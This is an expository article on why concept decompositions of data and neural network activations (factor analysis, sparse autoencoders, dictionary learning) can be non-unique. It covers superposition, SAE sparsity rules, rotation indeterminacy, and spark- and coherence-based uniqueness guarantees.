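# Non-unique concept decompositions: more latent factors than observed dimensions, and factors that only fit noise

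## Factors, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A concept decomposition rewrites a vector of measurements as a weighted sum of simpler parts, each meant to represent one underlying cause or concept. Psychologists decompose test scores this way (factor analysis), engineers decompose mixed recordings (independent component analysis), and vision researchers decompose patches of photographs (dictionary learning). More recently, researchers have decomposed the activations of neural networks, which are the lists of numbers a network computes at a layer for a given input. Researchers can't observe the parts directly, so they have to infer them from the sums, and quite different sets of parts can add up to the same data.

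In its linear form the model is

x = Az + e

Here x is one data vector of n numbers. A factor is a concept or cause assumed to have helped generate the data, and there are m factors. The matrix A is the dictionary. Its columns are called atoms, and each atom is the direction in which one factor changes x. The code z lists the amount of each atom in x, and at most k of its m entries are nonzero. The noise e is the part of x that the weighted sum of atoms leaves out, and it has variance s² in each of the n dimensions. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions (m greater than n) is overcomplete.

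Factors have different names in different fields. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists sources, factors of variation, latent variables, features and concepts. Interpretability researchers mostly use "feature", often for both the assumed concept and the unit an algorithm has learned. The two need separate names because an algorithm always returns atoms, whether or not they match any factor.

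In a toy layer with two dimensions, three factors ("bridges", "neuroscience" and "French text") have atoms of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A passage about neuroscience has the code z = (0, 2, 0). With a little noise, e = (−0.10, 0.05), its activation vector is x = (−1.10, 1.78). The code can be estimated by taking the inner product of x with each atom, which gives −1.10, 2.09 and −0.99, and setting the negative results to zero. The result, (0, 2.09, 0), is close to the true code. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same triangle to show when decoding fails. The three atoms sum to zero, so an input with all three factors at equal strength produces the same vector as an input with none, and no decoder can distinguish them.

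### Why expect more factors than dimensions

The triangle is a small case of superposition, in which a layer stores more factors than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to compress five factors of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the factors were active all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each factor was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon.

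Overlap causes interference, meaning that one active factor looks like slight activity in its neighbours. The resulting error is small when factors are rarely active. Shi and colleagues work through an example in which two on-off factors share a single dimension, with atoms +1 and −1, and each is active independently with probability p. A decoder that reads positive values as the first factor and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are active, so its total expected squared error is 2p². Giving the dimension to one factor and ignoring the other has an expected error of p. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 if the factors share the dimension and 0.01 if one is ignored.

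High-dimensional geometry also helps, because although only n directions can be mutually perpendicular, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can store and give access to exponentially many factors if only a few are active on any one text. That condition is plausible for language. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives the intuition that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence contains very few.

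It is less certain that large networks work this way. Klindt and colleagues found that an image network's activations for an elephant and for a pink ball add up to roughly its activations for a picture of both, and that the effect held across ten further examples. This supports the "weighted sum" part of the model but does not show how many factors there are. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, report strong superposition in four families of open language models, though they treat individual tokens (words or word fragments) as the factors and measure the models' output layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. An interpretable overcomplete dictionary is weak evidence that m exceeds n, because single neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there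 are enough neurons for every factor to have its own, and dictionary learning can return interpretable atoms where there is no superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Classical sparse coding searches, separately for each x, for the few atoms that rebuild it best. In general that search is computationally intractable, and even the approximate versions are too slow for billions of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small neural network that guesses the code in one pass. With hats for estimates, its two halves are

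encoder: ẑ = σ(Wx + b)

decoder: x̂ = Âẑ + c

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W, adds an offset b and applies a rule σ that sets most entries to zero. The decoder adds up the atoms in Â, each weighted by its entry in ẑ, plus an offset c. Training adjusts W, b, Â and c by gradient descent to reduce the reconstruction loss, the average of ‖x − x̂‖². A latent is one hidden unit, together with its atom and its activation rule. Nobody knows m for a real network, so the researcher picks the number of latents.

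In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One latent in the largest SAE was active on text that described or mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, though the SAE was trained only on text.

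A hidden layer this wide could copy its input exactly without revealing any structure in it, so the SAE's usefulness depends on how it enforces sparsity. SAEs commonly use one of four rules to do this.

The oldest, L1, sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function) and adds a penalty λ·Σẑᵢ to the loss. Counting the nonzero entries would be a more natural penalty, but a count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. L1 makes the codes too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose one atom of length 1 is active with true strength z, without noise. The SAE minimises (z − ẑ)² + λẑ, which is lowest at ẑ = z − λ/2 rather than at z. The SAE can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every code and doubling every atom, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains. Fixing the atoms at length 1 prevents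 this. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each code entry by the length of its atom inside the penalty.

TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries for each input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. TopK avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher set the sparsity directly, but it uses the same k for every input, even when an input needs fewer latents.

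*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the B·k largest entries across a batch of B inputs, so the number of latents used can vary between inputs. In the paper's experiments, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the code for one input no longer depends on the others in the batch.

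JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The penalty is based on the number of active latents. Because this count has no useful gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an artificial one in a narrow window around each threshold. Researchers can control the sparsity only indirectly, by trying different values of λ.

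Barez and colleagues report that L1 now serves mainly as a baseline, and that Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU. *AbsTopK* (2025) proves that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each correspond to one step of a standard optimisation method under a particular sparsity penalty (L1 for ReLU, the number of active factors for JumpReLU and TopK). Choosing an activation function therefore means making an assumption about how the factors behave.

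### Scoring and comparing decompositions

Two numbers usually describe an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. Explained variance is the share of the data's variance that the reconstruction captures:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs had an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 65%.

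Reconstruction scores can make an SAE look better than it is. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE. By one common measure, this preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, where 0% is its performance with the activations set to zero. But the altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

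To check whether two dictionaries contain the same atoms, which L0 and explained variance don't measure, researchers use cosine similarity, the inner product of two atoms divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for atoms that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular atoms and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers then pair up the atoms of the two dictionaries. A lenient procedure matches each atom to its most similar counterpart, even if several atoms share the same one. A strict procedure finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Both procedures are summarized by the average similarity or the share of pairs above some cutoff. Two random directions in 768 dimensions (the width of GPT-2 Small, a common test model) typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, and the best match for a random direction among 24,576 random atoms is around 0.15, so a match of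 0.9 is far higher than random directions would produce by chance.

### What "identifiable" allows

Pairing is necessary because some differences between dictionaries mean nothing. Take any permutation matrix P, which reorders the atoms, and any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, which stretches or flips them. Then

Az = (APD)(D⁻¹P⁻¹z)

so the new dictionary APD with the new code D⁻¹P⁻¹z gives exactly the same x, with exactly as many active entries. *BLISS* (2026) calls such pairs scale-permutation equivalent. Order, sign and scale are conventions, and SAEs settle two of them by design. Atoms of length 1 fix the scale. Codes that cannot go negative fix the sign, although a factor that runs in both directions, say from praise to blame, then needs two opposite atoms. Only the order stays arbitrary.

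A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it up to order, sign and scale. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use a version of identifiability that researchers can check without knowing the true factors. It requires independent training runs, given unlimited data, to arrive at approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. They treat this as a precondition for finding the true factors, but it does not guarantee finding them, since every run could arrive at the same wrong dictionary.

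### Three ways to miss the factors

An SAE can return the wrong atoms for three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

One problem is non-uniqueness, meaning that several decompositions fit the data equally well. If two factors always appear together in the same proportion, the data contain only the sum of their atoms, and countless pairs of atoms have that sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate factors that always occur together. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), non-uniqueness is especially common with overcomplete dictionaries, where only strong structural assumptions can identify the true dictionary. Even when the dictionary is fixed, the code may not be unique. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative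 that reconstructs the inputs equally accurately but activates different latents for some of them. More data of the same kind does not help, but further assumptions might. Sparsity is the best studied of these.

The objective can also be misleading, so that a wrong answer scores better than the right one. Gao and colleagues give an extreme case. An SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time can reconstruct everything perfectly, because it can fill the space densely with atoms and assign each input to its own. Its L0 is 1 and its explained variance is 100%, but it has found no structure. Noise can cause the same problem in more ordinary cases. The true dictionary with the true code leaves an average squared error of ns², which is the noise itself, so any decomposition with a smaller error has fitted some of the noise. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that the sparsity setting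 can mislead too, because an SAE trained at the wrong L0 learns incorrect atoms. Better optimisation makes this failure worse, and the remedy is a different objective. A spurious solution is a decomposition that scores at least as well as the true one without containing its factors.

The last is failed training, where the right answer scores best but gradient descent doesn't find it. The visible symptom is dead latents, which stop activating altogether. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, the share of dead latents rose from 2% to 35% to 65% as the number of latents grew. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term to reactivate dead latents. The encoder is a subtler obstacle. Nelson and colleagues suspect that one matrix multiplication and a threshold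 cannot compute the best sparse code, even with the right dictionary.

On synthetic data, where the experimenter chose A, the experimenter can tell these failures apart by comparing the training loss of the true decomposition with that of the learned one. If the losses are equal but the atoms differ, the decomposition is not unique. If the learned decomposition has the lower loss, the objective is misleading, and if it has the higher loss, training failed. On a real network, the true A is unknown. Researchers can still train twice with different seeds (the seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices), and the resulting dictionaries often differ in part. Non-uniqueness and failed training explain this difference equally well, and even if the dictionaries agreed, the objective could still be misleading.

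## Why more factors than dimensions leaves the answer open

Even if the model x = Az + e is correct and there is no noise, an analyst still has to find the dictionary A and the code z for each x. Neither is uniquely determined when there are more atoms than dimensions.

### Which code, for a known dictionary

Take three atoms in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and suppose they stand for "French", "poetry" and "French poetry". A code for the point (1, 1) has to satisfy

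z₁ + z₃/√2 = 1 and z₂ + z₃/√2 = 1

These two equations in three unknowns have a line of solutions: z = (1 − t, 1 − t, √2·t) for any number t. At t = 0 the code is (1, 1, 0), which is French plus poetry, and at t = 1 it is (0, 0, 1.41), which is French poetry alone. Every other solution uses all three atoms. Only the code at t = 1 uses a single atom, so the sparsest code is unique.

Sparsity fails to settle the matter for the point (2, 1). Its codes are (2 − t, 1 − t, √2·t). None of them uses a single atom, and three of them use two:

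(2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1.41) and (0, −1, 2.83)

All three reconstruct the point exactly with the same number of active atoms. Most SAEs forbid negative entries, which rules out the last one but still leaves both "two parts French, one part poetry" and "French, plus some French poetry".

The same thing happens at realistic sizes, with much more freedom in choosing the code. If m atoms span n dimensions, the exact codes for any x fill a flat space of m − n dimensions. For an SAE with 24,576 latents on a 768-dimensional layer, that is 23,808 dimensions. Any n independent atoms can rebuild any x, so a limit of k = n active atoms hardly narrows the choice. Below n, most vectors have no exact code, so finding one starts to be informative. How far below n the limit has to be to guarantee a unique code depends on a property of the dictionary called its spark. To prove that a fixed dictionary can leave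 the code undetermined, Nelson and colleagues put extra atoms in a plane that two atoms already span, as in the three-atom example.

### Tolerance and the choosing problem

SAEs never reconstruct real activations exactly, so researchers accept any code with ‖x − Az‖ below some tolerance ε. This also admits a region of codes around each exact one. If two active atoms of length 1 have cosine similarity c, lowering one coefficient and raising the other by the same amount can move an exact code a distance of ε/√(1 − c) before the error reaches ε. That distance is ε for perpendicular atoms and ten times as large for near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.99.

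Tolerating some error also allows codes with different atoms. "French poetry" alone, at strength 2.12, reconstructs (2, 1) as (1.5, 1.5), which leaves 10% of the squared length unexplained. "French" alone, at strength 2, leaves 20%. Both codes are sparser than any exact code. These errors are not unusually large for the field, since Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

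This matters because researchers commonly explain an activation vector by listing the labels of its active latents. When two codes tie on error and L0, the same vector has two explanations, and the usual SAE criteria provide no basis for choosing between them. Interpretability researchers call this the choosing problem. Taking whatever code the encoder produces could make the explanation depend on the encoder, since a different encoder trained for the same dictionary might produce a different code.

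A tie-breaker can select one code, but which one depends on the tie-breaker. For (2, 1), the code with the smallest sum of absolute values is (1, 0, 1.41). The code with the smallest sum of squares is (1.25, 0.25, 1.06), which uses all three atoms. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde and Pearce, 2024) proposes replacing sparsity with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to communicate the code. That could favour (2, 1, 0) if 2 and 1 are common strengths for "French" and "poetry" and therefore take few bits to transmit. With other typical strengths, it could favour a different code.

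### Which dictionary

For any invertible m × m matrix M,

Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so the dictionary AM with the code M⁻¹z gives exactly the same data as A with z. Unless M only changes the atoms' order, sign and scale, it blends atoms together. Reconstruction cannot rule these blends out. In fact, if codes are unrestricted, *every* dictionary whose atoms span the n dimensions rebuilds all the data perfectly, including one drawn at random. Whatever an analyst learns about the atoms has to come from assumptions about z.

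Sparsity is one such assumption. It eliminates most choices of M, because blending usually turns a code with a few active entries into one with many, but some alternatives remain. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the data all lie along one direction v, so that x = av for some number a. Suppose an SAE can use up to two latents per input and has two atoms of length 1, tilted away from v by an angle θ on opposite sides. Their sum is 2cos θ·v, so giving each the strength a/(2cos θ) reconstructs x exactly. (Two more atoms, pointing the opposite way, handle negative values of a.) Another SAE can do the same with atoms tilted in a perpendicular plane through v. The cosine similarity between an atom of one SAE and an atom of the other then has absolute value cos²θ, which is 0.03 at θ = 80°.

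Both SAEs have zero error and an L0 of 2, yet their active atoms are almost perpendicular to each other, and each has a cosine of only 0.17 with v, the only true direction in the data. Because this data set has a single factor, the discrepancy comes from spare atoms in the dictionary, not a surplus of factors. Limiting the SAE to one latent per input would force it to use v, but a TopK SAE with k = 2 doesn't reach a lower loss by using one latent instead of two.

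### The rotation problem in factor analysis

Psychologists met the dictionary problem in a milder setting, with fewer factors than measurements. Classical factor analysis assumes that the factors are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is independent of them, and each measurement may have its own noise variance. The covariance matrix of the data is then

Σ = AAᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances (with s² in every diagonal position if they are equal). Now replace A by AR, where R is any rotation of the factors. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix,

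(AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ

and the covariance does not change. A Gaussian distribution with mean 0 has no other properties, so the two dictionaries imply the same distribution of data. As *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) puts it in terms of model fitting, every rotation has the same likelihood. An infinite sample would not help.

Suppose six school tests, three verbal and three mathematical, depend on two factors. In one solution, the verbal tests have weight 0.8 on a "verbal ability" factor, the mathematical tests have weight 0.8 on a "mathematical ability" factor, and all other weights are zero. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives all six tests weight 0.57 on the first factor and gives the verbal tests −0.57 and the mathematical tests +0.57 on the second. The rotated factors look like general ability and a leaning towards mathematics.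 The two solutions fit the scores equally well, but a psychologist would regard them as rival theories of the mind.

*Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) calls this the primary source of non-identification in factor analysis. Analysts usually deal with it by adopting a convention. The popular varimax method rotates the solution until each factor has a few large weights and many small ones. Another convention sets the entries of A above the diagonal to zero, but Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras (2020), in *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models*, note that the choice of which measurements to list first is then crucial. Analysts who follow the same convention get the same answer, but it is right only if the true factors have the structure the convention imposes. The problem is specific to Gaussian factors, and Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti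 (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, review how independent factors with other distributions can avoid it.

### Counting unknowns

Covariances limit the number of factors as well as their directions. A symmetric n × n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 different entries, and each supplies one equation. The dictionary has nm unknown entries and the noise has n unknown variances. Rotations account for m(m − 1)/2 of these unknowns, which no data could fix anyway. Setting the remaining unknowns equal to the number of equations gives the Ledermann bound,

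m ≤ (2n + 1 − √(8n + 1))/2

after Ledermann (1937), in *On the rank of the reduced correlational matrix in multiple-factor analysis*. Four measurements allow one factor, six allow three, and 768 allow 729.

When the number of factors is below the bound, the model can be tested against the data. With four tests and one factor, the covariance of tests 1 and 2 is a₁a₂, where aᵢ is the weight of test i, and the covariance of tests 3 and 4 is a₃a₄. The product of these covariances is a₁a₂a₃a₄, and so is the product of the covariance of tests 1 and 3 and the covariance of tests 2 and 4. If the two products differ in the real covariances, one factor cannot explain them. *Algebraic Factor Analysis* (Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant, 2008) derives such conditions for larger models. With five tests and two factors, there is only one equation of this kind, and it has twelve terms. With four tests and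 two factors there are none, though some inequalities still exclude certain covariance matrices. *Rank-Reducibility of a Symmetric Matrix* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that the matrices that m factors fit exactly have measure zero among all symmetric matrices if and only if m is below the bound. A perfect fit at or above the bound is therefore weak evidence for the factors.

The bound is not universal. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras point out that the number of factors can go up to n − 1 if the noise variance is the same in every dimension, as it is in this model. At least one direction then contains only noise, and s² can be determined from its variance. Either way, the limit is below n, so overcomplete dictionaries exceed it. An SAE with 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions has about 18.9 million dictionary entries, compared with 295,296 covariances.

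Past the limit, covariances do not determine even the number of factors. For the triangle of three atoms at 120 degrees, with independent factors of variance 1, AAᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix. Two perpendicular atoms of length 1.22 give the same AAᵀ. If the factors are Gaussian, a layer with three factors in superposition therefore produces data with the same distribution as a layer with two factors at right angles.

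### Known dictionary, uncertain factors

Even if the true A and the true noise variances are known, and m is smaller than n, the factor values (which psychologists call factor scores) remain uncertain, because the analyst has to work out m factor values and n noise values from the n numbers in each data vector. Wilson pointed out in the 1920s, in a review of Charles Spearman's book on general intelligence, that many different constructed variables could serve as Spearman's factor g. Peeters (2026) collects the later results in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*.

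How different can the candidates be? Let ẑ be the best linear estimate of one factor from the data, and ρ its correlation with that factor. The estimate has variance ρ², which is too small, since the factor has variance 1. To build a variable that meets every assumption of the model, add a random part τ, unrelated to the data, with variance 1 − ρ². But ẑ − τ meets the assumptions just as well as ẑ + τ, and the correlation between the two is

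ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

When ρ² = 0.5, the estimate has a respectable correlation of 0.71 with the factor, but the two candidates are uncorrelated with each other. Two people could therefore have the same dictionary, data and estimates, and mean unrelated things by "the factor". Peeters concludes that the weights in A do not strictly determine what a factor means.

Statisticians disagree about how much this indeterminacy matters. Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, and that reporting a range of plausible values deals with it. Peeters agrees that the range is worth reporting but denies that it solves the problem, because the estimate at its centre still lacks the distribution that the model assigns to the factor. His remedy is more measurements. If one factor affects n tests, each half factor and half noise, then ρ² = n/(n + 1). The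 minimum correlation between candidates is then 0.6 with four tests and 0.98 with 99. Peeters proves that, in general, the indeterminacy disappears only as n grows without limit while m stays finite and each factor affects a fixed share of the measurements.

Overcomplete dictionaries limit how high ρ² can be on average. For independent factors, the values of ρ² add up to the trace of AᵀΣ⁻¹A, which cannot exceed n, so their average over the m factors is at most n/m. With twice as many factors as dimensions, the average is at most 0.5, even without noise. With 32 times as many, as in the 24,576-atom example, it is at most 0.03, and the minimum correlation between candidates averages −0.94 or lower. For Gaussian factors, no decoder can improve on these figures, because the best estimate is linear. But a factor that is absent from most inputs is far from Gaussian, and a nonlinear decoder can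 use this to estimate it better. In the triangle, the best linear estimate has a ρ² of 0.67, but taking inner products and setting the negative ones to zero recovered the neuroscience passage's code almost exactly.

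## When sparsity makes the decomposition unique

With the atoms "French", "poetry" and "French poetry", the point (1, 1) had one code with a single active atom, but the point (2, 1) had three codes with two active atoms each. The linear dependencies among the atoms determine how many active atoms a code can have before it stops being unique.

### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero. In the example, no two atoms are parallel, but "French" plus "poetry" minus √2 times "French poetry" is zero, so the spark is 3.

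If a code for x has fewer than spark/2 active atoms, no other code for x is as sparse. To see why, suppose that z and z′ are different codes for the same x, each with at most k active atoms. Then

A(z − z′) = Az − Az′ = 0

and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. Some set of at most 2k atoms is therefore linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 2k. If k is less than spark/2, this is a contradiction, and z′ cannot exist.

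The rule cannot be improved without further assumptions. The smallest set of dependent atoms has a weighted sum equal to zero, and moving about half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives one vector with two codes. For example, the same vector could be coded as "French" plus "poetry" or as "French poetry". In this example spark/2 is 1.5, so the rule covers only codes with one active atom.

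An analyst can also use the rule to certify a code. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010) point out in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* that a code with fewer than spark/2 active atoms is the sparsest possible, even if the analyst found it by guessing.

Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. If the atoms are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the spark equals n + 1 with probability 1. A generic dictionary with n = 768 and m = 16,384 therefore has a spark of 769, and every code with up to 384 active atoms is unique. SAEs of this width often use about 64 active atoms, which seems well within the safe range.

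A trained dictionary need not be generic, though, and computing its spark is NP-hard. A single pair of identical or exactly opposite atoms brings the spark down to 2, and then the rule covers nothing. Nelson and colleagues note that SAEs with nonnegative codes often contain nearly opposite pairs. (The rule is too pessimistic about those, because it allows negative codes. A nonnegative code gains nothing by using both atoms of an opposite pair.)

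### Coherence

Mutual coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. It is easy to compute and puts a floor under the spark. Suppose p atoms of length 1 are linearly dependent with weights w₁, …, w_p, and let w₁ be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the zero sum with the first atom gives

|w₁| = |w₂⟨a₂, a₁⟩ + … + w_p⟨a_p, a₁⟩| ≤ (p − 1)·μ·|w₁|

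so p is at least 1 + 1/μ. The spark is then at least 1 + 1/μ too, and a code is unique if its number of active atoms is below

(1 + 1/μ)/2

*An Improved Lower Bound of The Spark With Application* (2012) gives this bound alongside the spark rule.

Overcomplete dictionaries cannot have a coherence of zero. The Welch bound, which Forstater and Strohmer (2026), in *Conic Frames, Cosine Measure, and Gaussian Frames*, restate, is

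μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1)))

with equality only if every pair of atoms has the same absolute cosine and the atoms cover all directions evenly. For n = 768 and m = 16,384, the minimum is about 0.035. Then (1 + 1/μ)/2 is 14.7, so even the best conceivable dictionary of this size has a coherence guarantee that stops at 14 active atoms. Nelson and colleagues train SAEs with 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional activations and keep 40 active. There the guarantee stops at 15.

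Ordinary dictionaries do much worse. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.21, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most two active atoms. A single pair with a cosine of 1/3 or more lowers that limit to one. Barez and colleagues say high coherence is probably unavoidable in language-model activations because the factors themselves are correlated. As an alternative, they describe fine-tuning the language model together with the SAE while pushing the atoms towards right angles. This makes the codes easier to identify, but the codes then describe the altered model, not the original.

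### Why exact uniqueness and stability differ so much

The spark rule guarantees uniqueness for up to 384 active atoms, but the coherence rule does so for at most 14. Part of the gap comes from the coherence proof, which assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that they all add up in the same direction. The rest comes from a real difference between exact and noisy data.

Spark depends on whether atoms are linearly dependent, but not on how close they are to being dependent. For example, a dictionary with two identical atoms has a spark of 2. Moving one of them by a millionth of its length in a random direction can raise the spark to 769, which makes codes with up to 384 active atoms unique. But swapping one of these atoms for the other changes the reconstruction by only a millionth, so any larger noise hides the difference.

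The restricted isometry property fills this gap. A dictionary has it at level k with constant δ_k if

(1 − δ_k)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k active atoms, where δ_k is the smallest number for which this holds. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Giryes and Elad (2013), in *Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary*, state its connection to spark: if δ_k is below 1, the spark is greater than k.

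Suppose now that x = Az + e, that the noise e has length at most ε, and that an analyst accepts any code ẑ with at most k active atoms and ‖x − Aẑ‖ ≤ ε. Then A(z − ẑ) has length at most 2ε. Since z − ẑ has at most 2k active entries, the restricted isometry property at level 2k gives

‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ)

Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten use a slightly sharper version, 2ε/α, where α is the smallest length that Az can have when z has length 1 and at most 2k active atoms. The spark condition requires only that α be greater than zero, so they can prove that every code in the uniqueness range is stable, meaning its error is at most proportional to the noise. But the factor 2/α can be enormous.

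Random dictionaries illustrate this at realistic sizes. If k = 64, two codes can differ in up to 128 atoms. For a typical set of 128 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the smallest stretch is about 0.59, so the code error is at most 3.4ε. If k = 384, two codes can differ in up to 768 atoms, and the smallest stretch for a typical set of that size is about 0.0007. The code error can then reach nearly 3,000ε, so the code is unique in practice only if the measurements are essentially perfect.

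These are typical sets, whereas α and δ₂ₖ refer to the worst one, and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms has more than 10³²³ sets of 128, too many to check. Random dictionaries have the restricted isometry property with high probability if n is at least C·k·log(m/k) for some constant C. With k = 64, k·log(m/k) is about 355, so this guarantee would apply only if C were below 2.2, and the usual proofs need a larger constant. A trained dictionary is also not random. Nelson and colleagues avoid searching every set by checking an approximate version of the property only on combinations of atoms used to represent the data.

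Unlike the spark limit, the coherence limit also guarantees that the exact code with the smallest L1 penalty is the sparsest one, so noiseless data don't require the intractable search. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten give the example of a dictionary of 1,000 atoms in 500 dimensions, where codes with up to 250 active atoms are unique, but L1 minimization is guaranteed to find them only if they have at most 11.

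Good reconstruction is not evidence that a code is unique. Giryes and Elad built a dictionary of 2,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions. Half of the atoms were combinations of three others, so the dictionary's spark was at most 4. They generated data from sparse codes, then used L1 minimization to try to recover the codes and the data from random measurements. They usually recovered the data but almost never the codes.

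### When the dictionary is unknown too

If the dictionary is known, a single data vector can be enough to determine its code. To determine the dictionary as well, an analyst needs many vectors that share atoms in different combinations.

Suppose k = 2. Vectors that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and vectors that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet along the direction of atom 1. A rival dictionary that also uses at most two atoms per vector has to reproduce both planes. If the first plane contains enough vectors, at least two of them must use the same pair of rival atoms, and that pair then spans the plane. The same holds for the second plane. The rival's planes therefore meet along the same line, so the rival must also contain atom 1.

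This argument requires that different sparse codes produce different data, which is the spark condition (a spark above 2k). *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) derives the same requirement from a more general theory. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that this condition is enough for uniqueness when the data are noiseless and the samples are suitable. Earlier, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein had to assume that the rival dictionary also met the spark condition and that every code had exactly k active atoms. Dropping these assumptions matters because, in practice, nobody can check the spark of the dictionary an algorithm returns.

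Let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. Hillar and Sommer construct k·C(m, k)² codes that work for every dictionary meeting the spark condition. For m = 10 and k = 2, that is 4,050 samples. If the dictionary is fixed first and the code strengths are random, (k + 1)·C(m, k) samples are enough with probability 1, which is 135 in the same case. Both results require samples from every combination of k atoms.

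In their paper, they also warn against judging a dictionary by how its atoms look. They used a random matrix to compress 16 × 16 pixel patches of photographs to half their size, then used sparse coding to learn a dictionary from the compressed patches. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the familiar edge-like atoms of natural images, so the codes had captured the right structure.

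### Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended these results to noisy data, fewer combinations and rival dictionaries of the wrong size. Their conditions concern groups of k atoms that occur together:

- Each atom belongs to the same number of groups, r.
- The groups that contain a given atom have only that atom in common.
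- The atoms in any two groups, taken together, are linearly independent.
- Each group has more than (k − 1)·C(m̂, k) samples, where m̂ is the number of atoms in the learned dictionary, and any k of these samples have linearly independent codes.

Suppose a learned dictionary of m̂ atoms reproduces the noiseless part of every sample to within ε, using at most k atoms per sample. If the noise and the accepted reconstruction error are each at most η, then ε is at most 2η. If ε is small enough and m̂ = m, each true atom has a learned counterpart within C₁·ε of it, up to order, sign and scale, so the error grows at most linearly with the noise.

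The constant C₁ depends on the dictionary, the groups and the code strengths, and it grows when the subspaces spanned by different groups are nearly parallel. In the simplest case, k = 1, C₁ is 1 divided by the smallest strength at which an atom appears, so an atom that appears with strength 2 is recovered to within ε/2. The size of ε must be limited, because a large enough ε allows a dictionary to merge two factors and leave one atom dead. For example, if two perpendicular atoms of length 1 each appear alone with strength 1, a single atom halfway between them can replace both with an error of 0.71.

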